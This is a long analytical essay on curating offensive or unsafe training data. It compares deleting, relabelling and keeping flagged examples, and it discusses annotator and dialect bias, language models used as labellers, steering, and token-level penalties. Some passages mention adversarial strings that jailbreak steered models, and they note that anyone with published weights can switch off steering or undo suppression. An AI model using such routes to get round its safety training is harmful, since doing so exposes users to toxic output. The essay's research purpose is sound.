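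Google's Gemma scored safer when trained on the filtered data than when trained on harmless conversations alone. Removing bad examples shouldn't give a better result than never including them. The difference may be noise, or it may arise because the filtered data still contained most or all of the added safe answers to unsafe prompts, which the harmless-only data lacked. If so, some of the apparent benefit of removal may come from examples that the curator kept.

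Those safe answers are also the examples most likely to be deleted by mistake under a fixed cut-off. XSTest-Response supplied only 65 unsafe conversations, so deleting 100 examples removes at least 35 that are not unsafe. The refusals cover the same subjects as the unsafe examples, so a ranking may well place them next. If all 35 came from the 121 safe answers, the model would lose 29% of the examples that teach it to refuse, whereas losing 35 of the 41,000 ordinary conversations would hardly matter.

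### Planted examples are easier to find

All these experiments start with clean data and add problem examples on purpose, because nobody knows the right answer for a real corpus to check a ranking against. But the planted examples in each test came from one collection, and they resemble each other and differ from the polite conversations around them. DABUF's target set came from the same planted examples, so its task was to find more examples from a group it already had samples of.

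Li and colleagues show that planted examples can be easy to find. They describe each example by the model's activations at the end of the prompt, joined to a gradient taken at the first token of the response. On Llama 3, the top 100 examples by this measure were all planted, compared with 45% for LESS, an established gradient method. The first token is a sensible place to look for compliance, because a model often starts to help or refuse there, but it seems much less useful for finding offensive remarks later in a response, such as a sneer in the fourth paragraph of a film review.

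Offensive text is also far more common and more varied on the web than in Pan and colleagues' test. *Towards Safer Pretraining* estimates that 2.1% to 4.1% of web corpora is toxic, ten to twenty times the share in that test. Another 3.4% to 10.6% discusses the same subjects without promoting harm, as a news report on a riot does. If a ranking confuses the two, removing the flagged examples could discard more harmless text than toxic text and weaken the model's knowledge of those subjects.

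Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, offer evidence from data that nobody had poisoned. They score training examples against a direction in the model's activations, such as one found by a linear probe, that corresponds to a concept, rather than against individual test items. They ranked a real post-training dataset this way and trained on the 5% of examples ranked safest. The model kept its capabilities and behaved less harmfully.

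This is encouraging, but it differs from removing a few bad examples. Keeping 5% means deleting 95%, most of which must be harmless. That can be sensible in post-training, where a small, good dataset is often enough, but it would be a strange way to treat pretraining text. Removing flagged examples also doesn't always work better than deleting texts at random.

### Gender bias in naming occupations

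In their second experiment, Pan and colleagues tested whether attribution can address harms that are not on a classifier's list. The unwanted behaviour was treating men and women differently. The model's answers were occupations, which were short enough to use as targets without a classifier.

Here attribution beat the best existing detectors by up to 44.1 points of AUPRC, compared with at most 7.5 in the jailbreaking test. The larger gap would make sense if moderation classifiers detect abuse, since a biased example about someone's job may contain nothing rude.

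Retraining on the filtered data helped much less than one would expect from the detection scores. Llama-3-8B's results for men and women differed by 0.16 before filtering. Removing the examples with the highest influence lowered the gap to 0.14, while removing examples by text similarity raised it to 0.28.

The rise is easier to explain than the small fall. Suppose one training example describes a male surgeon and another a female surgeon. The two texts share nearly all their words, so a method that compares texts may delete both, or only the second, even though the second is the sort of example that counteracts the bias. Gradients depend on the answer as well as the wording, so they are more likely to distinguish the two. This is a guess about the cause, but it shows how removal can make a model worse when the method selects examples by their subject rather than by what they teach the model.

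One explanation for the small fall in bias is that a model like Llama was already trained on a vast amount of text in which surgeons are men and nurses are women. Deleting biased examples from the fine-tuning data doesn't undo that earlier training, so the curator would have to add something to counteract it. On this evidence, attribution is well suited to finding subtle bias, but the case for fixing it by removing the flagged examples is weak.

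### Material that nobody should hold

Some material is wrong to keep or pass on, regardless of what a model learns from it. A curator who accepts this has a reason to remove it that no retraining experiment could refute.

The best-known example is 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of photographs that researchers at MIT and New York University introduced in 2006 and others used to train systems that recognise objects. Its creators wrote code to search the web for pictures matching each word on a long list, some of them derogatory. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, nearly 2,000 images were labelled with a racial slur, others had labels such as "child molester", and the collection included photographs taken up women's skirts without their consent. The Next Web (2020) quotes a description of pictures labelled "whores" that showed women in bikinis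 or holding their children.

Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu found the offensive material by examining the images and labels directly, without using influence scores. In the summer of 2020 the creators apologised and took the dataset offline permanently, Fox News reported. Lero, the Irish research centre where Birhane worked, describes the withdrawal as a direct result of Birhane and Prabhu's research. The creators had considered cleaning the dataset instead, but the images measured only 32 by 32 pixels, and they said that even inspecting every image by hand could not guarantee finding all the offensive ones.

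Influence scores would have been the wrong tool for finding much of this material. A photograph taken up a woman's skirt wrongs her even if no model learns anything from it, and its influence score could easily be zero. Anyone who wants to remove such photographs has to search for them directly. They also have to delete the files, not just leave them out of the next training run. Fourteen years after the first release, Tiny Images' creators could only ask other researchers to delete their copies, and the request did not affect models already trained on them.

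This argument clearly applies to sexual writing about a real child, or to a post that gives a woman's home address and invites people to threaten her. It is much weaker for ordinary insults. Libraries hold plenty of racist books, and Han and Tsvetkov could not have trained their detector without a collection of abusive posts. A laboratory may have a good reason to keep such posts for testing, but no good reason to publish them where their targets will come across them.

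Even in Tiny Images, the argument for removal is stronger for some entries than for others. Deletion is the only decent option for the photographs taken up women's skirts, but a picture of a mother and child labeled with a slur could be fixed by changing the label. The creators withdrew the whole collection because they had no reliable way to find all the bad entries among 79.3 million, so the case for doing that weakens as methods for finding them improve.

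## The case for correcting flagged examples, and who checks them

A veiled insult labeled "harmless" trains a detector to give the wrong answer. Deleting the post removes the error, but the detector still needs other examples to learn that posts like it are offensive. Correcting the label removes the error and provides one of those examples. This is a big advantage when good examples are scarce, as they are for veiled insults, because keyword searches miss them and a random sample of social media posts contains very few. A curator who finds a thousand of them in the training data and deletes them all loses examples that would be expensive to collect again.

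The drawback of correcting a flagged example is that someone has to decide what the right label is. If they get it wrong, they add a new error to the data, while a mistaken deletion would only lose one post.

### Repairing a detector that missed veiled insults

Han and Tsvetkov's experiment is the most direct test of this view. They trained their detector to imitate Perspective because Perspective's own training data is private. Their posts came from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which crowdworkers had already rated for offensiveness. Of the 10,000 training posts labelled "harmless", 2,000 were veiled offences. They chose these by taking posts that most annotators found offensive to some group and keeping those with the lowest Perspective toxicity scores, so that their average score was no higher than that of ordinary Reddit posts.

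They then ranked the 10,000 posts by their influence on the detector's predictions for 100 other veiled offences that it had missed. The gradient product (TracIn, with one checkpoint from each of three passes through the data) put 290 veiled offences in its top 500 and 961 in its top 2,000. Reading 2,000 posts at random would turn up about 400. Influence functions put 806 in their top 2,000. Ranking by training loss alone put 775 there without using the 100 known offences, so it is a decent alternative for a curator who lacks the compute for gradients.

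Han and Tsvetkov tried two ways of correcting the top 2,000. In the first, they simulated a reviewer who checks each post against the corpus's own ratings and relabels only the 961 real offences. In the second, they flipped all 2,000 labels unread, including those of 1,039 harmless posts. The retrained detectors performed as follows:

| Training labels | Veiled offences caught | Harmless posts passed | Open abuse caught |
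|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.2% | 99.6% | 97.2% |
| Top 2,000 checked, offences relabelled | 37.5% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| Top 2,000 all flipped | 51.1% | 87.6% | 99.5% |
| Every label correct | 76.0% | 94.8% | 98.2% |

Flipping every flagged label catches more veiled offences but also raises more false alarms. That trade looks reasonable on this test, which has as many veiled offences as harmless posts, but hardly any real forum has that mix. Suppose 1 post in 100 is a veiled offence and the rest are harmless. Out of 10,000 posts, the detector trained on checked labels would catch about 38 of the 100 offences and wrongly flag about 240 harmless posts. The detector trained on flipped labels would catch about 51 and wrongly flag about 1,230, which is more than 70 extra false alarms for each extra offence caught.

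Detection improved roughly in proportion to the number of labels corrected. Correcting the 290 offences in the top 500 raised it to 10.4%, correcting 961 raised it to 37.5%, and correcting all 2,000 raised it to 76.0%. Nothing here suggests that a few very influential posts caused most of the problem. The ranking mainly saved reading time, and the detector was still trained on wrong labels for the thousand or so offences that the ranking missed.

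Han and Tsvetkov didn't retrain the detector after deleting the same posts, so the experiment shows that correction works but not that it works better than removal.

### Where automatic correction should stop

The share of real offences falls as one goes down the ranking, so a curator could flip the labels at the top unread and stop somewhere. The gradient-product ranking gives these figures:

| Place in the ranking | Veiled offences | Share | Break-even cost of a wrong flip |
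|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | 290 | 58% | 1.38 |
| 501–1,000 | 273 | 55% | 1.20 |
| 1,001–1,500 | 214 | 43% | 0.75 |
| 1,501–2,000 | 184 | 37% | 0.58 |
| 2,001–10,000 | 1,039 | 13% | 0.15 |

To get the last column, let *p* be the share of real offences in a block, *W* the harm from wrongly flipping a harmless post and *M* the harm from leaving an offence with the label "harmless". Flipping a post unread does expected harm (1−*p*)*W*, and leaving it alone does expected harm *pM*. Flipping is therefore better when

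$$\frac{W}{M}<\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If a wrong flip is as bad as a missed offence, the curator should flip only the top 1,000. If it's half as bad, flipping all 2,000 makes sense. If it's twice as bad, the curator should flip nothing without reading it first, because even in the top 500, 42% are harmless. On a forum where nearly every post is harmless, wrong flips are probably the worse mistake.

A third option is human review, which costs *R* per post. If reviewers are always right, review is better than flipping the label when (1−*p*)*W* is more than *R*, and better than leaving it alone when *pM* is more than *R*. The curator should therefore flip a label without review only when *p* is above 1−*R*/*W*, leave it alone when *p* is below *R*/*M*, and send the post for review when *p* is in between.

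Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, paid crowdworkers about 8 cents a label for German TikTok comments. At that price, three opinions on a post cost about 25 cents. If the curator would pay $1 to avoid either kind of mistake, automatic flipping is worthwhile only when the chance that a label is wrong is above 75%, and review is not worthwhile when it is below 25%. Reviewers should then read the top 2,000 posts, at a cost of $500, and leave the other 8,000 alone. If avoiding a mistake is worth $5, the thresholds become 95% and 5%, and reviewers should read all 10,000. A small dataset hardly needs a ranking at these prices. A ranking is much more useful with ten million posts, where three opinions on each would cost $2.5 million.

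Real reviewers also make mistakes, and a larger share of their changes will be wrong further down the list. Suppose a reviewer misjudges 10% of offensive posts and 10% of harmless ones. In the top 500, that reviewer would correctly relabel 261 offensive posts and wrongly relabel 21 harmless ones, so 7% of the changes would be errors. In the bottom 8,000, the reviewer would correctly relabel 935 offensive posts and wrongly relabel 696 harmless ones, so 43% of the changes would be errors.

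Outside an experiment, the curator doesn't know *p* in advance but can estimate it by having people read a random sample from each block. With 100 posts per block, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish the top 500 from the bottom 8,000 but not from the next 500.

### Why relabelling should beat deletion

By the estimate in the first section, relabelling one confidently mislabelled post has ten times the effect of deleting it. Kong, Shen and Huang (2022) prove a general result of this kind in *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling*.

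Suppose a detector gives a post's wrong label the probability *p* (no longer the share of offences). The loss under that label is −log *p*, and under the opposite label it is −log(1−*p*). The gradient of the second is −*p*/(1−*p*) times the gradient of the first. Deleting the post removes the first gradient and relabelling also adds the second, so

$$\text{gain from relabelling}=\frac{\text{gain from deleting}}{1-p}$$

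Relabelling has twice the estimated effect of deletion when the detector is undecided (*p* = 0.5), and a hundred times the effect at *p* = 0.99. The extra benefit is therefore largest for mistakes the detector has learned thoroughly.

This also changes which posts a curator should look at first. Suppose deleting post A would bring a gain of 3 and deleting post B a gain of 1, but the detector gives A's wrong label a probability *p* of 0.5 and B's 0.95. Relabelling would bring a gain of 6 for A and 20 for B. In *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) test removal and label flipping separately for a similar reason, since the examples that matter most when removed may not be the ones that matter most when relabelled. A curator who plans to correct posts should divide each score by 1−*p* before ranking them.

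Kong and colleagues' proof assumes that the changes are tiny, that the effects of separate examples add up, and that the curator has a trusted set of examples like those the model will be used on. Relabelling 2,000 posts breaks the first assumption. The paper's experiments support the theory for simple models. With logistic regression, relabelling gave a lower test loss than deletion on nine of ten datasets and tied on the tenth. Some of the gains were small. On News20, a collection of newsgroup posts, the loss was 0.516 with the original data, 0.507 after deletion and 0.501 after relabelling.

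Relabelling had mixed results with neural networks. On an image-recognition task, it reduced one network's loss from 0.77 to 0.61, while deletion slightly increased it. With a simpler network that had learned the task badly, relabelling raised the loss from 1.16 to 1.26, which was worse than deletion. Kong and colleagues think the simpler network's poor predictions made it hard to identify the harmful examples.

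Relabelling too many examples can make even a simple model worse. In a set of 11,684 handwritten digits with no planted errors, relabelling the 71 most harmful examples reduced the loss from 0.0245 to 0.0207. Relabelling 530 raised it to 0.0903, almost four times its original level.

The method also chooses each new label to reduce the test loss, whether or not that label is true. With more than two classes, the result can be strange. Suppose a detector gives a post labelled "normal" the probabilities 0.5 for normal, 0.3 for offensive and 0.2 for hateful. If the influence score marks the post as harmful to training, Kong and colleagues' rule replaces its label with weights of 0 for normal, 0.29 for offensive and 0.22 for hateful. These weights may help training, but a human reader wouldn't describe the post that way. A curator who plans to share the dataset should keep the human labels and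 store the weights separately.

### Correcting without a reviewer

*InfFeed* (Banerjee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024) trains a classifier on one part of the data, finds the training examples that most influence its prediction for each post in another part, and relabels the post with the label most of those examples carry. One test used HateXplain, a collection of posts labelled hateful, offensive or normal. After further training on the second part, the classifier's macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each class equal weight, was 0.637 with the original labels and 0.653 with the revised ones. Flipping about 5% of labels at random reduced it to 0.543.

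Some corrections the paper presents as successes look like mistakes. One changes the label of a post with an ethnic slur for Mexicans from "hate speech" to "normal", and another changes the label of a post calling for Nazis to lose their jobs from "normal" to "offensive".

Voting also works poorly on veiled offences. It can fix an isolated error when the influential examples have the right label, but in Han and Tsvetkov's data every veiled offence had the same wrong label. The examples that most influence such a post are likely to be other veiled offences labelled "harmless", so voting would keep the wrong label. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that wrong labels among the influential examples can spread this way.

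In their second use of influence, a model labels new posts, and people recheck only those that seem to make its predictions on a validation set worse. On HateXplain, reviewers rechecked 17 posts, and accuracy rose from 61% to 65%, compared with 67% when people labeled every new post. The test set had only 500 posts, so the four-point gain amounts to 20 posts and is less remarkable than it seems. On the other five datasets, the gain was between zero and three points.

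For a language model, correction usually means swapping a preference pair or rewriting an answer, which takes more work than changing a label. *Correcting Large Language Model Behavior via Influence Function* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents LANCET, a method meant to avoid that work by leaving the examples as they are and training the model further. The training raises the probability of examples that made the bad outputs less likely, relative to examples that made those outputs more likely. It also penalises changes in the model's predictions on examples with little influence, so that the model doesn't forget other things.

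In the main test, the researchers mixed 1,890 unsafe examples with 39,819 safe ones and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them. On new prompts, a scoring model rated the harmfulness of its answers at 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. Retraining without the unsafe examples reduced this to 0.63, and LANCET reduced it to 0.59. Each figure has a margin of about 0.04, so LANCET's lead over retraining could be noise, but matching a full retraining is still useful. Training on corrected answers left the score at 0.72 to 0.73. This is weak evidence against correction, because the corrected answers covered only prompts on which the model had visibly failed, and the bad answers in the unsafe training examples were left unchanged.

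LANCET also reports a problem with negative scores. If a user asks how to make money illegally, a training example about robbing banks can make an answer about selling drugs less likely, because the model can give only one answer. The bank robbery example then looks like a good influence, and further training would reinforce it. Grouping similar bad outputs and scoring them together largely solved the problem. A curator could make the same mistake with insults, since an example that makes one slur less likely may do so by teaching another.

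### When people disagree about the right label

Correcting flagged examples is easier when there is a right label to restore. Han and Tsvetkov used the corpus's ratings as the right answers, and those ratings can look odd. One of the 20 random "veiled offences" they print is a half-Mexican man's complaint that a bank teller asked him "What are you?" and told him he looks Middle Eastern. Relabelling posts like his as offensive would teach a detector to flag people who report racism. The detector would also score well for doing so, because the test posts come from the same corpus. For 12.6% of the veiled offences with more than one annotation, the annotators did not all agree that the post was offensive.

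Disagreement is more common in HateXplain. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* that 42.6% of it was about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. A standard classifier trained on majority labels was right on about 80% of the posts that annotators agreed about and 58% of the disputed ones. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because when two annotators outvote a third, a classifier that gives the third person's answer is counted as wrong. But when the classifier was wrong on posts at the boundary between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was still 71%, because the majority labels it was trained on didn't show that annotators had disagreed.

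Annotators can disagree without being careless, as *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) points out in its review of earlier research. People may interpret a joke the same way and still disagree about how bad it is. Influence scores can't settle such a dispute because they can show that a label affects the detector's output, but not whether the label is right.

Shared prejudice is a worse problem than open disagreement, because it doesn't show up in the votes. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on a widely used set of 25,000 tweets. Of the tweets that annotators considered harmless, it classified 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, but only 9.0% of those in English typical of white users. They trained a second classifier on another set of about 100,000 tweets. Of the tweets that annotators did not label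 abusive, it classified 26.0% of those in African American English as abusive, but only 4.5% of those in English typical of white users. They also found that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, though speakers of African American English understand both as harmless.

Annotators are part of the problem. When Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone, 42.5% of answers were "yes". This fell to 33.1% among other workers who were told which dialect the tweet was probably in. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a later study found that annotators who score higher on a scale of racist beliefs are more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. In a correction project, such a reviewer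 would leave veiled insults labelled "harmless" and relabel harmless dialect posts as offensive.

The bias shows up in other automatic tools too. In *How AI Fails* (2025), Unitary's toxic-bert classifier gave tweets in African American English an average toxicity of 0.28, compared with 0.15 for tweets in standard English. The two sets of tweets differed in content as well as dialect, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of matched sentences.

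Dialect bias is a reason to check labels carefully, but it isn't a reason to delete examples. A harmless dialect post labelled "offensive" is also a mislabelled example. The curator can trace false alarms to such posts and relabel them "harmless". Deleting them would leave the detector with fewer examples of the dialect to learn from.

### More reviewers, and different ones

The obvious remedy is to ask several people. If each reviewer is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time and a majority of five about 6%. Hakimi and colleagues' data offer some support for using a majority vote. Their crowdworkers agreed only moderately about which comments were hostile to immigrants, but an independent expert agreed with the majority on 88% of comments, and on 96% of those where the crowd was unanimous. However, a majority vote can't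 correct a bias that most reviewers share, as is often the case with dialect bias.

Narrower questions also help annotators agree. In a pilot with one broad question about hostility, Hakimi and colleagues' annotators agreed little more than chance would predict. The team then asked separately whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. Agreement was much higher, and the split also showed that people differed mostly over the second question. For veiled insults, a curator could ask separately who the post is about, whether it demeans them, and whether the writer endorses that view or only reports it. The last question would have helped with the man at the bank.

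Another reply is to ask members of the group that the post targets, who may notice insults that others miss and recognise friendly uses of a slur. But they don't all agree either. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators judged posts containing slurs that some members of their own groups have reclaimed. Agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.06, 0.15 and 0.21 for the three slurs. The study had only 21 annotators, recruited through organisations for AI researchers, and they didn't know who had written the posts. Reclaimed slurs are also unusually hard to judge, and members of a group would probably agree more about a joke that calls them poor or criminal. Even so, one reviewer from the targeted group isn't enough to decide a label.

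The curator can also record reviewers' disagreement. If two of three reviewers call a post offensive, its training label can be 0.67 rather than 1, and the loss is then lowest when the detector also outputs 0.67. Another design gives the detector a separate output for each annotator. Neither method removed the gap between agreed and disputed posts in Muhumuza and colleagues' experiments. Vote-share labels left it at 22 points, and separate outputs widened it to 28. But when the model with separate outputs made mistakes at the boundary, its confidence averaged 50% instead of 71%, which is valuable if people review the detector's uncertain verdicts.

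A sensible policy is to flip a label when reviewers clearly agree that it is wrong, and to use the vote share as the label when they split. This reduces the effect of disputed posts on the detector and avoids treating a two-to-one vote as certain.

### Language models as reviewers

Language models are an attractive alternative because they cost little and spare people from reading abuse. Hakimi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label about 26,000 comments for $28, whereas 3,800 human labels cost $316. They trained four kinds of classifier on each set of labels and tested them against human majority votes. Three of the four did better with GPT-5.2's labels. The best of these reached a macro-F1 of 0.771, compared with 0.726 with human labels. With only 3,800 labels from each source, most of the classifiers did about equally well on either set, so much of the advantage came from being able to afford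 more labels.

How the question was asked affected the model's labels, as it had affected people's. GPT-5.2 labelled 30% of the comments as hostile to immigrants when asked a single broad question, but 22%, close to the human rate, when asked the two narrower questions. Some bias remained, though. Every version the team tried, including one built on the Chinese model Qwen3.5, flagged comments about border control more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points.

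A curator should be more cautious about using such a model to approve individual corrections. Crowdworkers checked a sample of comments and confirmed only 61% of those that GPT-5.2 had called hostile. Some of the other 39% must be human error, since most of these comments had just one human label, but 61% is still too low to justify flipping labels based on the model's label alone. The classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels were also more confident when they were wrong. They made 11–30% of their errors with more than 90% confidence, compared with 2–14% for those trained on human labels. Sending only the uncertain cases to people would miss these confident errors.

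Dialect bias also persists. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on pairs of messages with the same content in standard and African American English. All but one labeled the African American English version toxic more often, by nine percentage points on average. Newer models may do better, but the usual check, comparing a model's labels with human labels on a small sample, is unlikely to show whether they do, because few posts in the sample will be in the dialect and the human labels may share the bias. Törnberg's method is a better check. The curator rewrites some harmless posts and some veiled insults in another dialect, has the model label both versions, and counts how often the label changes. If it changes often, people who know the dialect should review those posts before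 anyone relabels them.

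## The case for keeping offensive text and limiting its effect

A detector needs offensive posts in its training data to learn to flag them, so correcting a post's label is often better than deleting the post. A similar argument applies to language models. People ask chatbots whether a colleague's message is insulting, what a slur in an old novel means, or why a joke upset someone, and a company may use the same model to moderate a forum. A model trained on little abusive text will probably do these jobs badly, and filtering toxic text out of training data does seem to weaken a model's ability to detect toxicity. On this view, developers should keep the flagged texts in the training data and limit their effect on what the model writes.

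To limit the effect of offensive texts without discarding them, developers can train the model on them as usual and control its behaviour afterwards, penalise the model for predicting the offensive words, or label the texts as offensive so that the model learns to distinguish them from other text.

### Adding 4chan to the training data

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for adding some offensive text, not just keeping it. They reason that a concept often corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, and that these directions overlap because there are far more concepts than dimensions. If toxicity overlaps with informal speech, for example, pushing the activations away from toxicity will also make the model sound stiff.

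They first tested this idea on a tiny model. It had to fit 12 artificial sequences, four from each of three sources, into four dimensions. For each sequence they measured its entanglement, the largest overlap between its direction *v*ᵢ and any other:

$$E_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

All the directions have length 1, so the result is 0 if a direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. The average for twelve directions in four dimensions can't be less than 0.43, and here it was about 0.8. When one source was rare, its sequences were more entangled than the rest, and adding data from that source brought them down towards the same level. In this experiment, more examples removed a disadvantage but didn't make the rare sequences clearer than the common ones.

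Li and colleagues then trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, on about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text. They added posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board in steps of 5%, up to 25%, while keeping the amount of filtered text constant. To see how well each model represented toxicity, they trained a linear classifier, or probe, for each attention head (a component that passes information between tokens). Each probe used the head's activations to distinguish toxic from harmless statements about minority groups.

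The average probe was roughly 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate with 25% 4chan data than with none. This difference is small but very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002). Li and colleagues put more weight on an increase in the number of highly accurate heads, because their method of controlling the model uses only the best ones.

They also listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. By their count, about 11 of the tokens were toxic for the model trained with 4chan data, and 6 for the model trained without it. The first list also contains "Jew" and "Jews", and the second contains "Gay". The direction seems to reflect the groups being insulted as well as the insults, so pushing a model away from it could make the model less likely to mention those groups at all.

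### Toxicity after steering

The control method is steering, which shifts the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity while the model writes. Li and colleagues tried three strengths on prompts from two collections, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, and scored the continuations with Perspective, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column of the table is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step of ordinary text. Lower is better. (Li and colleagues report the loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to that loss.)

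| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered text only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 13.5 |
| Filtered text only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 13.9 |
| Filtered text only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 15.2 |
| Filtered text only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 17.8 |
| With 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 13.7 |
| With 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 14.2 |
| With 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 17.3 |
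| With 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 25.3 |

Without steering, training on 4chan data makes the model much more toxic. With weak steering, the 4chan model is less toxic than the filtered-text model on both ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, at about the same perplexity. The advantage is less clear with stronger steering. At similar perplexities, the 4chan model with medium steering is far less toxic than the filtered-text model with strong steering on ToxiGen, but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. The lowest toxicity scores come with a perplexity of 25, which is a serious loss of quality.

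Adding more 4chan data helps only up to a point. Toxicity after steering fell as the share of 4chan data rose to 10%, then rose again, though it stayed below that of the filtered-text model. Training on preference pairs showed a similar pattern, with ToxiGen scores of 38.9 with no 4chan data, 33.9 with 5%, 27.5 with 10%, 26.9 with 15% and 29.3 with 20%. The 4chan data helped much less after training on good example answers, where the score was 39.3 for the filtered-text model and 37.6 with 10% 4chan data.

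Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated strings that make a model more likely to comply with a harmful request. With strong steering, the attack worked on 46% of 200 requests for the filtered-text model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. The margin of error on that difference is about ten percentage points, so the models may be equally vulnerable.

Li and colleagues varied the share of a whole forum. They didn't test whether a model benefits from the particular texts that influence scores pick out, which is the main difficulty for someone deciding about flagged texts. 4chan is also extreme, and a corpus that is 10% 4chan is different from one with 10% offensive sentences scattered across ordinary websites. The models were small, each mixture had only two training runs, and Perspective, the only measure of toxicity, misses many veiled insults. The result is good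 evidence against assuming that less offensive text always gives a better final model, but weak evidence for any particular percentage. Li and colleagues say that developers should find the right share by experiment.

Also, if a company publishes the model's parameters, anyone can turn off the steering and get the version that scores 46 instead of 31.

### Penalising the offensive words

Coalson and colleagues, by contrast, try to stop the model from learning to write offensive text. In their removal experiment with Pythia-160M, even deleting half of the documents had reduced toxicity by only a third, while perplexity rose by 21% and accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 13%.

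They then kept all the text and changed the loss. Let *p*ⱼ be the probability that the model gives to token *j* after reading the tokens before it, and let *T* be the set of tokens that their influence ranking selected, about 2% of the total. The new loss is

$$L=-\sum_{j\notin T}\log p_j+\lambda\sum_{j\in T}\log p_j$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss on all the other tokens, which falls as the model predicts them better. The second has the opposite sign, so it falls as the model gives the selected tokens less probability. The number λ sets the strength of this penalty.

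Suppose the ranking selects "idiot" in "My landlord is an idiot", and the model gives that word a probability of 0.2. In ordinary training, the word adds 1.6 to the loss, and training reduces this by making "idiot" more likely. With λ = 1, the word adds −1.6 instead, and lowering its probability to 0.01 changes this to −4.6. Because the selection includes one neighbour on each side, training also penalises the model for predicting "an". Penalising the neighbours reduced toxicity considerably but raised perplexity from 20.8 to 21.9 in Pythia-410M.

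The second term has no lower limit, since the logarithm keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. This probably explains why training broke down when λ was above 1. The models repeated tokens endlessly, and their toxicity scores rose above 0.8.

The main measure was expected maximum toxicity, which is Detoxify's highest score among a model's 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives it for Pythia-1B, along with the same measure from a second classifier that specialises in implicit toxicity:

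| Method | Toxicity (Detoxify) | Toxicity (second classifier) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 0.548 | 18.7 |
| Replacing documents that Detoxify flags | 0.375 | 0.404 | 18.6 |
| Training on preference pairs | 0.437 | 0.401 | 19.1 |
| Penalising selected tokens | 0.118 | 0.245 | 22.2 |

By either measure, the penalty reduces toxicity far more than filtering does, but the improvement is about fivefold with Detoxify and a little over twofold with the second classifier. Detoxify was also used to choose the toxic test items behind the influence ranking, so its figure may be too favourable. Implicit toxicity may also be harder to suppress.

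Penalising also did much better than the removal experiment on the same small model, Pythia-160M, where it reduced toxicity by 82% and raised perplexity by 4%. However, the removal experiment deleted whole documents and chose them with a cruder ranking that often picked out harmless ones. Setting λ to 0, which removes the selected tokens from the loss but keeps them as context, gives a fairer comparison. In Pythia-410M, toxicity was 0.57 with ordinary training, 0.30 with λ = 0 and 0.14 with λ = 1. More than half of the improvement therefore came from no longer training the model to predict those tokens, and the rest came from the penalty.

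One argument for adding a penalty is that every filter misses something. *DETER* (2026), which tests suppression on medical text, reports that its filter would leave 15% of medical documents in the data at the threshold that best balances missed documents against false positives. A model can still learn from the missed documents, and a penalty on the ones the filter found may counteract some of that learning. The same should hold for insults, but medical knowledge and rudeness are different enough that this would need to be tested.

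The larger models lost more fluency. Perplexity rose by 19% in Pythia-1B and 29% in Llama-3.2-1B. Coalson and colleagues attribute this to their small training set of a billion tokens and expect a smaller increase with more data, but they didn't have the computing power to test that. Applying the penalty during further training of an existing model takes less computing power. This reduced toxicity by a factor of three to five and raised perplexity by at most 0.5%, and about 400 million tokens were enough for most of the gain. A company with a finished model would probably want to try this first.

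### Should a model represent toxicity at all?

Li and colleagues want a model to have a clear internal representation of toxicity, because people can then steer the model. Coalson and colleagues consider it an advantage that their penalised model seems to lack such a representation. They took 426 prompts to which the ordinary model responds with a toxic word, and estimated how likely toxic words were at each layer. In the penalised model, the average probability never exceeded 0.4% at any layer. In the ordinary model, it rose from about the tenth layer onwards, and training on preference pairs changed this only in the last three layers, where it lowered the probability from 16% to 13%.

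Their second test gives a different impression. They subtracted the average activations on harmless prompts from those on toxic prompts and added multiples of the resulting vector to each model's last layer. Adding more of it made the ordinary model more toxic. Adding it to the penalised model had no effect, but subtracting it raised expected maximum toxicity to 1.0, the highest possible score. The penalised model must therefore still encode some difference between toxic and harmless prompts, and this difference helps to suppress toxic words, an effect that someone with access to the parameters could reverse.

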